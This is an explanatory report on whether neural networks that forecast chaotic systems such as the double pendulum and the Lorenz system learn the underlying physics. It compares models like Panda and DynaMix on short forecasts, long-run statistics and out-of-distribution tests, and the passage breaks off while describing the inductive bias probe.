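# Do neural networks that forecast chaotic systems learn the physics, and how can they be tested outside their training data?

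## Chaotic systems, forecasting networks and four meanings of "learning the physics"

A neural network can learn to forecast a physical system from recordings alone. Researchers give it many examples of a state and the state that followed, and an optimisation procedure adjusts its weights until its predictions are close to the recorded states. Such forecasters have been built for pendulums, turbulent flows and the weather. In many of these projects, researchers don't give the network the equations of motion, so they don't know in advance whether it will learn something equivalent to those equations or only regularities that work near the training data and fail elsewhere.

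In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially on average while the motion stays bounded. The system is deterministic, meaning that its present state fixes its whole future. But because small errors grow, a forecast eventually fails even if the law behind it is exactly right, so a failed long forecast is weak evidence against the law. Two standard examples, the double pendulum and the Lorenz system, differ in ways that affect what a test on them can establish.

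### The double pendulum

A double pendulum is one pendulum hanging from the end of another. Four numbers give its state: the angles θ₁ and θ₂ that the upper and lower rods make with the vertical, and the two angular velocities θ₁′ and θ₂′. (A prime marks a rate of change in time, a double prime an acceleration.) Jiménez López and García-Garrido (2024), in *Chaos and Regularity in the Double Pendulum with Lagrangian Descriptors*, derive the equations of motion for any masses and rod lengths. For two equal masses m on massless rods of equal length l, with g for gravity and D for θ₁ − θ₂, the equations come down to

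2θ₁″ + θ₂″ cos D + θ₂′² sin D + 2(g/l) sin θ₁ = 0

θ₂″ + θ₁″ cos D − θ₁′² sin D + (g/l) sin θ₂ = 0

and the energy is

E = m l² (θ₁′² + ½θ₂′² + θ₁′θ₂′ cos D) − m g l (2 cos θ₁ + cos θ₂).

The first part of E is the kinetic energy and the second is the gravitational potential energy. Without friction, E is a conserved quantity, meaning a function of the state that stays constant along a trajectory. A simulation of the pendulum solves the two equations for the accelerations, as myPhysicsLab's *Double Pendulum* does, and then advances the four numbers in small time steps.

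Whether a double pendulum's motion is chaotic depends on its energy. Cabrera, Leonel and Marti (2023), in *Regular and chaotic phase space fraction in the double pendulum*, simulated a pendulum with unit masses and lengths from a grid of starting states at each energy, measured from the hanging rest position, and counted how many led to chaos. The chaotic share was close to zero at the lowest energies and grew exponentially up to about 10.5 joules. Above 25 joules almost every starting state led to chaos, but from roughly 100 joules the share fell again. For scale, standing the lower rod upright while the upper one hangs down takes about 19.6 joules.

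The motion is orderly at both ends of this range for simple reasons. In small swings the sine of an angle nearly equals the angle, so the equations become nearly linear and the motion is a sum of two steady oscillations. At very high energy gravity hardly matters, and the pendulum very nearly conserves its angular momentum as well as its energy. In an interactive simulation by Brockmann, two pendulums that start 0.001 degrees apart almost always diverge soon, but the chaos disappears when the user switches gravity off. Energy and angular momentum are then both conserved, which leaves the motion only two dimensions, too few for chaos. *Dynamics of a double pendulum with distributed mass* (2008) reports the same passage from order to chaos and back for a pendulum made of two plates, so the pattern does not depend on treating the masses as points.

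So a test on a double pendulum may involve no chaos, depending on the energy of the starting states. Some of the network studies discussed below use only low energies, where there is little or no chaos.

### The Lorenz system, attractors and basins

Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist, published his system in 1963 as a much reduced model of air that warms from below and cools from above. Its state is three numbers: x for the strength of the circulation, y for the temperature difference between rising and falling air, and z for the distortion of the vertical temperature profile. They change according to

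x′ = σ(y − x)

y′ = x(ρ − z) − y

z′ = xy − βz

with the usual parameter values σ = 10, ρ = 28 and β = 8/3. From almost any start the trajectory soon approaches the same butterfly-shaped set and then circles on it for ever, now round one wing and now round the other, without repeating itself. This set is an attractor, the set of states towards which trajectories of a dissipative system settle. An attractor may be a point, a cycle or, as here, a chaotic set. Lorenz had only simulations to go on. According to *Computing geometric Lorenz attractors with arbitrary precision* (2017), the proof that his equations have such a chaotic attractor came in 2002.

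The frictionless double pendulum, unlike the Lorenz system, has no attractor, and Lyapunov exponents show the difference. A Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate at which nearby trajectories separate (positive) or converge (negative). A system has as many exponents as its state has variables, one for each independent direction in which a small cloud of starting states stretches or shrinks. For the Lorenz system, *Lyapunov Exponents of Two Stochastic Lorenz 63 Systems* (2017) lists 0.9056, 0 and −14.5721. The positive exponent makes the system chaotic. The exponents sum to about −13.67, the exponential rate at which the cloud's volume changes. The volume therefore shrinks more than 800,000-fold in each unit of time, and the cloud approaches a set with zero volume.

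Cabrera and colleagues explain that the double pendulum's Lyapunov exponents are λ, 0, 0 and −λ, which sum to zero. A cloud of starting states in the space of angles and momenta stretches and folds but keeps its volume, so it can never settle onto a region of smaller volume.

*Prediction of chaotic dynamics from data* (Magri, Novoa and Özalp, 2026) describes how to measure the largest Lyapunov exponent. One runs the system until it has settled on its attractor, copies the state, shifts the copy by a tiny amount (between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻³) and runs both. The logarithm of the gap, plotted against time, has a straight section whose slope is the exponent. For the Lorenz system, averaging over ten shifts gave 0.929, compared with 0.905 from a more careful method. The procedure requires only that one can run the system from a chosen state, so it works on a trained network as well as on the original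 equations.

An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of starting states that lead to it. At the usual parameter values, the Lorenz system has one attractor, whose basin includes practically every starting state. At ρ = 10 it has two, each with its own basin. Both are steady states, with the air turning in opposite directions. In *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) call systems with several attractors multistable and expect most complex systems in nature to be multistable. One of their examples is a model neuron that either rests or fires repeatedly, depending on its starting state.

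Invariant statistics are long-run properties of the motion, such as how often each region is visited and the Lyapunov exponents. For a region B of the state space the first of these is the share of time that a long trajectory of duration T spends in B,

μ(B) = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ 1_B(x(s)) ds,

where 1_B equals one when the state x(s) lies in B and zero otherwise. These properties can be predictable when the trajectory is not. Magri and colleagues give the example of one flow simulation run on two different numbers of processors. Rounding differs slightly between the runs, and after a few time steps the two flows look completely different at any given instant, yet their statistics should agree.

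### How far ahead a forecast can reach

The largest exponent sets a limit on forecasts. An initial error δ grows on average to δe^(λt) after time t. If the forecast counts as useful until the error reaches a tolerance Δ, it lasts for

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

For the Lorenz system, with λ about 0.906, an initial error of 0.001 and a tolerance of 1, this comes to 6.91 divided by 0.906, or about 7.6 time units. Cutting the initial error a thousandfold, to one millionth, adds only another 7.6, and this holds for the exact equations as much as for any network. *Quantifying the computability of the Lorenz system* (2013) puts the limit for computation with 16-digit numbers at about T = 48. The formula gives 41 for an error of 10⁻¹⁶ and the same tolerance, which is close enough for a rule based on an average rate. Lorenz's machine could compute a solution reliably only to about 25, although he ran it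 to 60.

Comparing a long forecast with the true trajectory, state by state, is therefore a poor test of whether a model has the right law. Göring and colleagues reject the mean squared error for this purpose, partly because even a perfect reconstruction would score badly. Slight uncertainty in the starting state or a little noise soon produces a large error.

The logarithm also makes models look more alike when they are compared by forecast length. *Dissipative Lagrangian Neural Networks for the Interpretable Modelling of Passive Mechanical Systems* (2026) compares four networks on measurements of a real double pendulum. Their forecasts diverged from the measured motion after 1.48 to 1.75 seconds on average. The best two lasted 1.75 and 1.64 seconds, but the energy error of the first was only about 40% of the second's.

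### How a network forecasts

Forecasting networks are usually trained to predict one step ahead. Training adjusts the weights of a network F to minimize the average of |F(x(t)) − x(t + 1)|² over pairs of successive states, x(t) and x(t + 1), from a recorded trajectory. A rollout is a longer forecast made by feeding each prediction back into the network as its next input.

During training every input is a true state, but in a rollout only the first one is, and each later input carries the errors of all the steps before it. In a chaotic system those errors grow at the rate λ. They can also push the rollout into states that the training data never covered, where nothing has constrained the network's output. On the measured pendulum, a few forecasts by one of the four networks, a neural ODE, became unstable in a way no real pendulum could. The one-step error has no term for energy, the shape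 of the attractor or any other long-run property. A network that gets these right does so as a by-product of training or because its designers added something for that purpose.

Three types of network come up repeatedly. A reservoir computer is a recurrent network, meaning one that carries an internal state from step to step. Its internal weights are random and fixed, and only its output layer is trained. A neural ODE outputs the rate of change of the system's state, which an ordinary numerical solver integrates into a trajectory. A transformer takes in a sequence of past states and combines them by attention, a mechanism that computes how much weight each one should have in the next prediction.

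### What "it learned the physics" may mean

A researcher who says that a network has learned the physics of a system may be making any of four claims:

- The network's short forecasts are accurate.
- Its long rollouts have the right invariant statistics.
- It has the right law over the whole state space, including regions that its training data did not cover.
- It contains, or analysis can extract from it, a description in a physicist's terms, such as an energy, a momentum or a formula.

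Accurate short forecasts are the easiest to demonstrate and the most common evidence. They do not entail any of the rest.

A network's forecast can look accurate over each short step and still go wrong over the long run. In *Exactly conservative physics-informed neural networks and deep operator networks for dynamical systems*, Cardoso-Bihlo and Bihlo (2023) trained networks to solve a system over a short interval and then chained the solutions together. One test case was the Lorenz equations without the damping terms, a non-chaotic system that has two conserved quantities and whose trajectories should be closed loops. They trained the network on intervals of 0.25 time units and chained 500 of them. The chained solution drifted outwards and settled on a nearly closed orbit that the true system does not have. When the same kind of network solved the double pendulum at low energies, where most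 motion is regular, the energy drifted steadily. Training used the equations instead of measurements, so noisy data cannot explain either failure.

For chaotic motion the check has to be statistical. *Harnessing omnipresent oscillator networks as computational resource* (2025) requires that a reservoir computer imitating the Lorenz system match that system's two largest Lyapunov exponents, and that all its other exponents be negative. The others must be negative because a reservoir has many more internal dimensions than the Lorenz system's three, and any motion in the extra dimensions must die away. A low one-step error does not guarantee that a reservoir meets these conditions. Meeting them does not guarantee good forecasts either, since a program that ignored its input and replayed an old recording of the Lorenz system would have nearly perfect statistics but no forecasting ability.

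The double pendulum shows how a network can forecast accurately in one region without learning the law that holds elsewhere. Suppose a network trained on small swings learned exactly the linear equations obtained by replacing sin θ with θ and cos D with 1 and dropping the terms in the squared velocities. At 10 degrees, these equations overstate the pull of gravity on a rod by half a percent, so short forecasts would be excellent. At 90 degrees, the overstatement is 57%. When a rod points straight up, the true turning force is zero, but the linear equations put it at its maximum. Linear equations of this kind also cannot produce chaos at any energy, so the network would miss the system's chaos, and test data from small swings would not reveal the failure. In multistable systems, a network can likewise be accurate in one basin and wrong in another. Göring and colleagues devise separate error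 measures for this problem and prove that general-purpose networks without suitable built-in structure will generally not learn a model that carries over to basins absent from training.

The fourth claim needs its own evidence as well, and Puiggros and Phani (2026), in *Learning momenta for Hamiltonian-based models*, supply an instructive case. Their network has some mechanics built in. It learns a Hamiltonian, which is the energy written as a function of positions and momenta and from which the whole motion follows, and it also has to find the momenta for itself, from data on angles, velocities and accelerations only. For the equal double pendulum the textbook momenta are

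p₁ = m l² (2θ₁′ + θ₂′ cos D) and p₂ = m l² (θ₁′ cos D + θ₂′).

After training on 4,000 states, the network reproduced its test trajectories very accurately. The four test releases had energies less than 3 joules above rest, so the motion was mostly regular. The learned momenta followed the same general trends as the textbook momenta but were different quantities. Infinitely many pairs of Hamiltonian and momenta describe the same motion, and two training runs on the same data can produce different pairs.

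Puiggros and Phani then recovered the textbook momenta with high precision by putting the velocities implied by the learned Hamiltonian into the formulas above. This result is weaker than it may look, because any model that predicts velocities correctly would pass the same check, whatever it held inside, and the check requires the textbook formulas. But a physicist would accept the learned pair as a valid description if a permitted change of variables converts it to the familiar one. Whether the network "has" the momenta therefore depends on how much conversion one allows, which anyone looking for physical quantities inside a network has to decide first.

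### Three kinds of unfamiliar test

An out-of-distribution test uses states, parameters or systems that the training data did not cover. A network that passes one kind of test may still fail the others.

New initial conditions are the mildest change, and they don't always lead to unfamiliar states. One long trajectory of the Lorenz system at its usual settings visits the whole attractor, so a new start soon leads back to familiar states. Göring and colleagues therefore class such tests as ordinary, even though the motion is chaotic. A start in an unseen basin does lead to unfamiliar states. So does a start at a new energy in the frictionless double pendulum, because each trajectory keeps its initial energy. Recordings of small swings therefore contain no large ones, however long they run.

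Changing a parameter changes the law the system follows. Lengthening the rod does this to the pendulum, and lowering ρ from 28 to 10 makes the Lorenz system, which was chaotic, come to rest. A network that receives only the current x, y and z cannot detect the change, because the same three numbers now lead to a different next state. It needs the parameter as an extra input, or enough of the recent past to infer it.

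Tests on new systems depart furthest from the training data. A zero-shot forecast predicts the behavior of a system absent from training, using a short stretch of its history and no retraining. A network with a single law fixed in its weights cannot usefully do this. A network making such a forecast must either infer the type of system from the history or continue the series by a method that does not require identifying the system.

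Systems with known equations suit interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network's internal computations represent, because researchers can check their findings against the right answer. They can generate data from any initial state and at any parameter value, compare the network's Lyapunov exponents with the true ones, and check a quantity found inside the network against the energy or the momenta at every state. Recordings of a brain or a financial market don't allow these checks because the true equations are unknown. However, Göring and colleagues observe that work on reconstructing systems from data has relied overwhelmingly on simple synthetic benchmarks, mostly with a single attractor or within a single regime of motion. A network can do well on all of them without being tested on the unfamiliar basins that real systems are likely to have.

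## The view that a good forecaster has recovered the dynamics

Some researchers hold that a network which forecasts a chaotic system well has recovered the system's dynamics, even if it was never given the equations. Their best evidence comes from long rollouts. A network trained only on recordings may produce rollouts that trace the right attractor and separate from one another at the right exponential rates, even though it was not trained directly to reproduce either property. These rates, called Lyapunov exponents, are especially strong evidence because they depend on how the network's output changes when its input changes slightly. A recording contains only states, and a curve could pass through all of them and still have the wrong slopes. On this view, a network with the right exponents has learned something equivalent to the law of motion, at least on the attractor.

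### From single systems to a benchmark of 135

The argument took its modern form in 2017, when Jaideep Pathak, Edward Ott and colleagues published *Using Machine Learning to Replicate Chaotic Attractors and Calculate Lyapunov Exponents from Data*. They trained reservoir computers on data from the Lorenz system and from the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation, which models a flame front and is chaotic in both space and time. They then computed Lyapunov exponents from rollouts of the trained networks, and the positive ones agreed closely with those of the true equations.

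Success on one or two systems could reflect a lucky match between method and system. *Model scale versus domain knowledge in statistical forecasting of chaotic systems* (Gilpin, 2023) therefore tested 24 forecasting methods on 135 low-dimensional chaotic systems and scored them on 17 measures. For each system, a method received a recording of ten typical oscillations, 1,000 points in all, and then forecast up to 50 more in a rollout. To keep the comparison fair, Gilpin tuned only one setting per method, the number of past points it takes as input at once.

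The best methods stayed accurate for an average of 14 Lyapunov times, where one Lyapunov time (1/λ) is the time an error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. Recent studies of single systems had reported about ten, and about five was typical before large networks came into use. The leading methods included transformers and N-BEATS, a deep network for general time series, and none was built on the assumption that the data came from a dynamical system. Reservoir computers were competitive with about a hundredth of the training time, and some physics-based methods did comparatively well when data were scarce.

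Errors grow about 1.2 million-fold in 14 Lyapunov times. If the best networks really stayed within the error tolerance for that long, their initial errors were less than a millionth of the tolerance, which would be hard to explain unless they had very nearly the right law. But Gilpin's main error measure is an average over the whole forecast so far, so an accurate start can offset a later failure, and the networks were probably less precise than this calculation implies.

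Another of Gilpin's findings fits the view less well. If a network had learned the exact law, its forecasts should fail soonest for the systems with the largest exponents. But among the large networks, accuracy correlated only weakly with the exponent, and not at all at long horizons. Gilpin offers two explanations. The networks may still be too imperfect for the exponent to limit their accuracy, which would mean that errors in the learned law still matter more than the butterfly effect. Or other properties of a system may also affect how predictable it is.

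The best forecasters in the benchmark also reproduced Lyapunov exponents and fractal dimensions better than the others. Gilpin suggests that accurate pointwise forecasts are a prerequisite for reconstructing an attractor. If this were generally true, short-term accuracy would be good evidence about long-run behavior, but later results on networks trained for different purposes make Gilpin's claim doubtful.

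### How to measure a network's long-run behavior

Two nearby runs are enough to measure the largest exponent. Measuring all of them requires the network's Jacobian J, the matrix of slopes that gives the effect of a small change in each input variable on each output variable. Software for training networks can compute it exactly. The calculation has four steps:

1. Run a rollout until it settles on the attractor, and attach to the current state a set of perpendicular unit vectors, one for each variable. These are the columns of a matrix Q₀.
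2. At each step t, multiply the vectors by the Jacobian at the current state, which stretches and turns them as the network would stretch and turn small displacements.
3. Make the vectors perpendicular and of unit length again by factoring the product, J(xₜ)Qₜ = Qₜ₊₁Rₜ₊₁, where R has zeros below its diagonal. The sizes of its diagonal entries are the growth factors for that step.
4. After n steps of length Δt, average the logarithms of the growth factors: λᵢ = (1/nΔt) Σ ln |Rᵢᵢ|.

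Without the third step, all the vectors would soon point in the direction of fastest growth. On the Lorenz system, one direction grows about 8,600-fold in ten time units while another shrinks by a factor of about 10⁶³, and ordinary computer arithmetic can't recover the shrinkage from a product dominated by the growth. In *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024) ran this kind of calculation for 30,000 steps from 10,000 different starting states to measure the exponents of their trained networks.

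If a network takes in a long stretch of history and has no simple map from one state to the next, one can estimate the largest Lyapunov exponent from the forecast itself. Hemmer and Durstewitz (2025), in *True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics*, take each point of the forecast, find a close neighbor that the trajectory visited at a very different time, and follow the gap between the two for up to 50 steps. The average logarithm of the gap rises roughly in a straight line, and the slope of that line is the estimated exponent. This method does not give the other exponents.

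To compare visited regions, they divide the state space into boxes, 30 along each axis, which makes 27,000 for a system with three variables. They count how often a true trajectory of 10,000 steps visits each box and do the same for the forecast. With pᵢ for the true share of visits to box i and qᵢ for the forecast's share, the mismatch is

D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

This is zero if the shares agree in every box, and it grows when the true system often visits boxes that the forecast rarely enters. It ignores the order of the visits, so a forecast could move around the attractor at the wrong speed without penalty. Hemmer and Durstewitz therefore also compare power spectra, which show how strongly each frequency contributes to the motion.

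### Panda and forecasts of unfamiliar systems

Each network in Gilpin's benchmark learned one system at a time. A network that makes accurate zero-shot forecasts, for systems it wasn't trained on, provides stronger evidence that it has recovered the dynamics, because it can't have memorized those systems' attractors. Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025) built such a network, *Panda*, and had to generate thousands of chaotic systems to train it.

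They started from 129 published systems with three to ten variables each and bred new ones from them. An evolutionary procedure picks two systems, a and b, adds random noise to their parameters and lets one drive the other:

x′ = f_a(x)

y′ = κ_b f_b(y) + κ_a f_a(x)

Here f_a and f_b are the two laws of motion, and the factors κ put them on a similar scale. The procedure then discards any candidate that comes to rest, escapes to infinity, repeats itself, moves at only a few regular frequencies or has no positive estimated exponent. About 20,000 systems remained for training. For testing, Lai and colleagues withheld 20 of the 129 founders and all their descendants, which gave about 9,300 more systems. No relative of a withheld founder appears in training, but the same procedure generated both sets, so the test systems are new members of the same broad family rather than a different kind of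 system.

Panda is a transformer with 21 million parameters. It takes in 512 past points of each variable, cuts them into 32 patches of 16 points and expands each patch with products, sines and cosines of its values. Some attention layers then combine patches of the same variable from different times, and others combine different variables at the same time. The model predicts the next 128 points and makes longer forecasts by feeding its predictions back in as input. It was trained on three variables at a time but accepts any number.

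Panda forecast unfamiliar systems from 512 points of context, about five typical oscillations under the sampling rule used for the data. Its median percentage error was 27.6 over the next 128 points and 46.3 over the next 512. The errors for Chronos, a general-purpose time-series transformer with 200 million parameters, were 36.0 and 53.5. Much of Panda's advantage came from its training data. When Lai and colleagues trained a 46-million-parameter Chronos further on their evolved systems, its error over 128 points fell from 38.2 to 27.0, close to the 26.2 of a Panda of similar size. Panda's lead was larger in mean absolute error.

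An experiment on the make-up of the training data also supports this view. Lai and colleagues trained Panda on eight datasets with the same total number of points. The most varied had about 20,000 systems with one trajectory each, and the least varied had about 156 systems with 128 trajectories each. Errors on unfamiliar systems fell steadily as the number of systems rose, so new attractors helped more than extra trajectories on familiar ones. The results suggest that the network was learning something that chaotic systems have in common, but they don't show what it was. It could be a way of identifying laws from a short history, or a large stock of typical wave shapes.

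### Recordings, flames and flows

Lai and colleagues also tested Panda on measurements of a filmed double pendulum, a crawling worm's changing posture and the voltages of 28 connected electronic oscillators. It beat the further-trained Chronos on all three. Its advantage on the oscillators grew with the strength of their connections, as one would expect if attention between variables helped, because Chronos forecasts each variable separately. The double pendulum may have been closer to Panda's training data than the other two were, since a simulated one is among the 129 founders.

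Panda's transfer to partial differential equations, which describe quantities that vary in space as well as time, was more surprising. Panda was trained only on systems with a handful of variables, yet it forecast the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky flame front and the trail of vortices behind a cylinder better than the other pretrained networks. It predicted the merging of flame fronts and the shedding of vortices. Lai and colleagues describe both flows as weakly turbulent, although vortex shedding is often nearly periodic and so a milder test of chaos. They also compared Panda with two networks designed for such equations, but they trained those networks on only the 512 points of context and to predict only one step ahead. They acknowledge that the comparison is not direct.

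It is hard to interpret the flame result as evidence that Panda recovered the governing equation. The Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation relates each point to its neighbors through spatial derivatives. Panda's attention between variables carries no information about their order, so the network has to infer which points are neighbors from their histories. It may have learned how the signals vary together without learning anything like the equation.

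Panda's attention patterns raise a similar question. An attention map records how much weight the network gives to each earlier patch when it updates a given patch. A network that worked like a numerical integrator would need only the latest states, so its weights would lie near the map's diagonal. Most of Panda's attention weight lay away from the diagonal. Some maps resembled recurrence plots, which mark when a trajectory returns close to an earlier state, and others had regular bands like those of a Fourier transform. Lai and colleagues also fed the network pairs of pure tones and measured how widely it spread its attention. The spread varied with the two frequencies in an intricate pattern, which they compare to resonance in a physical system. A version of the network without attention between variables lacked this pattern.

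These patterns suggest that Panda uses much of its context. They are evidence against the simplest form of the view, in which the network infers the equation and then steps it forward in time. They don't establish what Panda does instead, because an attention map shows where information could flow and not how later layers use it.

### DynaMix and the loss of long-run statistics

Panda's designers chose to maximize short-term accuracy, and as a result its long rollouts gradually flatten towards the mean, which the true system never does. A likely reason is that training minimized the squared error. Once the future is too uncertain to predict, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all possible futures, and on a chaotic attractor that average hardly changes.

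Hemmer and Durstewitz designed their network, DynaMix, to preserve long-run behavior. It has only about 10,000 parameters and consists of ten small recurrent networks, or experts. Each expert updates its internal state z by

zₜ = A zₜ₋₁ + W Φ(zₜ₋₁) + h,

where A and W are matrices, h is a vector, and Φ sets negative values to zero in two of the 30 entries and leaves the rest alone. An expert is therefore almost linear, and the two exceptions supply the nonlinearity that chaos requires. At every step, a further network compares the current state with all the states in the context, takes features from the parts of the context that match best and decides how much weight each expert's prediction should get.

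Training used 34 three-variable systems, some chaotic and some cyclic. Every ten steps, the observed part of the network's state was reset to the true data. Between resets, the network ran on its own output, so training penalized errors that built up over several steps. The resets kept those errors from growing out of control.

Hemmer and Durstewitz tested DynaMix on 54 other systems, forecasting 10,000 steps from 2,000 points of context. The regions its forecasts visited and their power spectra were closer to the truth than those of Panda and every general time-series model they tried. Over the first ten steps, it was about as accurate as the best of them. Training on Lorenz-type systems alone gave worse results, which agrees with the finding on Panda that variety matters.

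They conclude that general time-series models don't reconstruct dynamics. Most of these models forecast each variable separately, although the variables of a dynamical system depend on one another. The models are also trained to forecast over short horizons, and they are prone to context parroting, in which a network repeats stretches of its input instead of predicting how the motion will change. For the Lorenz system, the estimated largest Lyapunov exponent was about 0.87 for the true data, 0.96 for DynaMix's forecast and 0.02 for Chronos's. An exponent near zero means that neighboring stretches of the forecast don't separate, as in a repeating cycle, even though the Chronos forecast can look like a Lorenz trajectory at a glance.

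Lai and colleagues also included DynaMix in their tests, where the ranking depended strongly on the forecast horizon. To measure late behavior, they forecast 3,584 steps, discarded the first 1,536 and compared the regions visited during the remaining 2,048. Lower is better for every measure in the table.

| Network | Median percentage error, first 128 steps | Median percentage error, first 512 steps | Mean mismatch of visited regions, last 2,048 steps |
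|---|---|---|---|
| Panda, 21 million parameters | 27.6 | 46.3 | 15.25 |
| Chronos, 20 million, trained further on the evolved systems | 30.3 | 48.8 | 7.00 |
| Chronos, 200 million | 36.0 | 53.5 | 7.37 |
| DynaMix | 47.1 | 60.8 | 3.50 |

The best and worst short-term forecasters swapped places in the long run, where the best short-term forecaster was by far the worst. Each team's tests favor its own network to some extent. Lai and colleagues gave every network a context of 512 points and note that DynaMix improves with more. Hemmer and Durstewitz's main comparison used 2,000 points, but most transformers, including Panda, get worse with contexts longer than those they trained on. On the other hand, Panda's training data included variations of Hemmer and Durstewitz's test systems, which should have helped it. These differences don't easily explain such a large reversal at long horizons, and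 Lai and colleagues themselves report that Panda drifts to the mean.

The Panda paper claims that the model's forecasts preserve each system's characteristic Lyapunov exponent for up to 25 times the training horizon. As evidence, it shows that exponents estimated from the forecasts have nearly the same distribution across the test systems as the true exponents, except that Panda misses the largest values. The two distributions can match even if the forecasts have the wrong exponent for many individual systems. Each estimate also uses the whole forecast, including the early part before it flattens out.

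Hemmer and Durstewitz also trained several networks separately on the context of each of the 54 systems. Reservoir computers matched the visited regions best, with a median mismatch of 1.33 against 3.8 for DynaMix, but they had the largest ten-step errors, 0.86 against 0.35. Good long-run statistics evidently don't require the best short forecasts, which bears on Gilpin's suggestion that pointwise accuracy comes first. Without retraining, DynaMix came close to two of the three purpose-trained networks on visited regions, but reservoir computers, an old and simple method, did much better when trained on each system.

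### How a small error can go with the wrong attractor

Park and colleagues studied the gap between short-term and long-run accuracy in a simpler setting. They trained neural ODEs on 10,000 points from a Lorenz trajectory, with a time step of 0.01. One network had an average relative error below 5% on 8,000 test points, so by the usual standard it had learned the system. But its rollouts left the butterfly-shaped attractor and visited the wrong regions.

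They then trained the same kinds of network with an added term that penalizes errors in the Jacobian:

|F_nn(x) − F(x)|² + c |J_nn(x) − J(x)|².

Here F is the true map from one state to the next, J is its Jacobian, the subscript marks the network's versions, and c sets the weight of the second term. One-step errors were comparable to before, but the long-run behavior was much closer to the true system's. For a plain fully connected network, the distance between the true and learned distributions of states fell from 18.97 to 0.68, and the distance between the true and learned sets of Lyapunov exponents fell from 9.70 to 0.012.

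A small error in a function's values can accompany a large error in its slopes. For example, adding 0.001 sin(1000x) to a function changes its values by at most 0.001 but its slope by as much as 1. The usual training error measures only errors in the values. Over a long rollout, the slopes determine how small errors grow or shrink, and so whether a state that strays from the attractor returns to it.

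The networks trained without Jacobians got the positive exponent of the Lorenz system about right, at 0.9, but got the negative exponent wrong. It should be about −14.5, and it governs how quickly the motion returns to the attractor. The recorded states lie almost on a surface, so they contain little information about how the dynamics change as the state moves off it. Adding states from the approach to the attractor, which lie outside the surface, did not correct the statistics. This matters for the evidence on Panda and DynaMix because both teams estimated only the largest exponent, which a network can get right while still having the wrong attractor.

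A network can also visit the right regions and still have the wrong exponents. Park and colleagues trained a residual network without Jacobians. Its distribution of states was fairly accurate, at a distance of 1.36 from the true one, but its exponents were off by 10.85. They also trained a generative model with built-in randomness on the Lorenz data. It reproduced the distribution of states well, but its law of motion was inaccurate and contained noise that the true system does not have.

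Park and colleagues back their experiments with a theorem. It builds on a classical shadowing result for an idealized class of chaotic systems. If two maps are close in both values and slopes, every trajectory of one stays near some trajectory of the other. This doesn't guarantee that a network gets the statistics right, because the true trajectory it follows may be unusual, with long-run averages that almost no other trajectory shares. The theorem therefore assumes that such cases are rare, but they do occur. On one simple map, networks with accurate values and slopes still learned the wrong Lyapunov exponents.

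Jacobian training helps a great deal. In Park and colleagues' 127-variable version of the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation, the best network trained with Jacobians got more than half of the first 64 Lyapunov exponents right to within 10%, while the best network trained without them got two. But this gives limited support to the view that networks recover the dynamics from data alone, because the training requires the true Jacobians. Researchers can calculate these if they have the equations, but must estimate them if they have only recordings, which Park and colleagues say can be demanding for systems with many variables.

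Training on several steps may achieve part of the same effect without Jacobians. Over ten steps, a wrong slope produces a visible error in the state, which ordinary training can correct. This would help explain why DynaMix did well. Park and colleagues left such methods out to keep the theory simple, so their results show what one-step training fails to guarantee, not that every network trained on recordings must fail.

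### Tiny disturbances in a weather network

A similar gap between forecasts and slopes has appeared in weather prediction. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2023), Tobias Selz and George Craig started Pangu-Weather, a network that forecasts global weather, from slightly different initial states. In physics-based simulations, very small disturbances grow extremely fast at first, which limits how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather. Pangu-Weather did not reproduce this fast growth. Taken literally, its behavior would imply that better measurements could extend forecasts without limit. When the initial differences were as large as the uncertainty in today's measurements, the network largely agreed with the simulations.

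Pangu-Weather responded realistically to disturbances of the size that matters in daily forecasting but not to much smaller ones, and this problem was not visible in its forecast scores. This is only one network, from 2023, and others may respond differently, but the result shows that a practical forecaster can have a failure similar to the one Park and colleagues found on the Lorenz system.

### How much of "learning the physics" this evidence reaches

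There is strong evidence that neural networks can make accurate short forecasts, including for thousands of systems outside their training data. There is also evidence that they can reproduce a system's invariant statistics, but this depends on the training method. DynaMix and some purpose-trained networks come close to the correct statistics on many systems, while Panda, the better short-term forecaster, fails to preserve them in long rollouts.

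A network can reproduce the invariant statistics perfectly and still have the wrong law in parts of the state space. For example, adding a term to the Lorenz equations that is zero on and near the attractor but large far away would not change any trajectory on the attractor, the regions visited, or the Lyapunov exponents. Tests of the kind described here could not detect the added term. In a system with several attractors, they also can't show what a network would do in an unseen basin.

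They are even weaker evidence for the fourth meaning, a description in a physicist's terms. A network can get a power spectrum or a list of exponents right without containing anything that corresponds to an energy, a momentum or an equation, and Panda's attention maps don't identify any such quantity.

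## The view that forecasters rely on shortcuts

A forecast can be accurate without coming from the law of motion. Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves on an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and anyone who knows a planet's ellipse can predict its position very well. But the ellipse alone doesn't give the force on the planet or the effect of one planet's pull on another. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation gives both, and it also explains the ellipses. Some researchers suspect that forecasting networks learn, at best, rules like Kepler's, which work on data like the training data but fail on questions that the law would answer.

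A good shortcut and the true law give the same forecasts on data like the training data, so those forecasts can't show which one a network has learned. Researchers have therefore given trained networks a different task, or looked for simple rules that forecast as well as the networks do.

### The inductive bias probe

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) proposed studying how a trained network learns something new. Many functions fit a small set of examples equally well, and which one a network learns depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to generalize in some ways rather than others. If a network has organized its inputs by their true physical state, it should give the same answer for two recordings that end in the same state, in any new task whose answers depend only on the state.

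Their test, the inductive bias probe, has five steps:

1. Choose a candidate state, such as the positions, velocities and masses of the bodies, and generate many small datasets. In each one, the answers follow a different made-up function of that state.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the pretrained network on each dataset, which means training it a little further.
3. Collect every copy's answers to the same new inputs.
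4. For each pair of inputs, measure how well the answer to one predicts the answer to the other across all the copies.
5. Repeat the procedure with an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state as its input, and compare the two sets of results.

The measure in the fourth step is

I(xᵢ, xⱼ) = −min_h E_D[ℓ(h(m_D(xᵢ)), m_D(xⱼ))],

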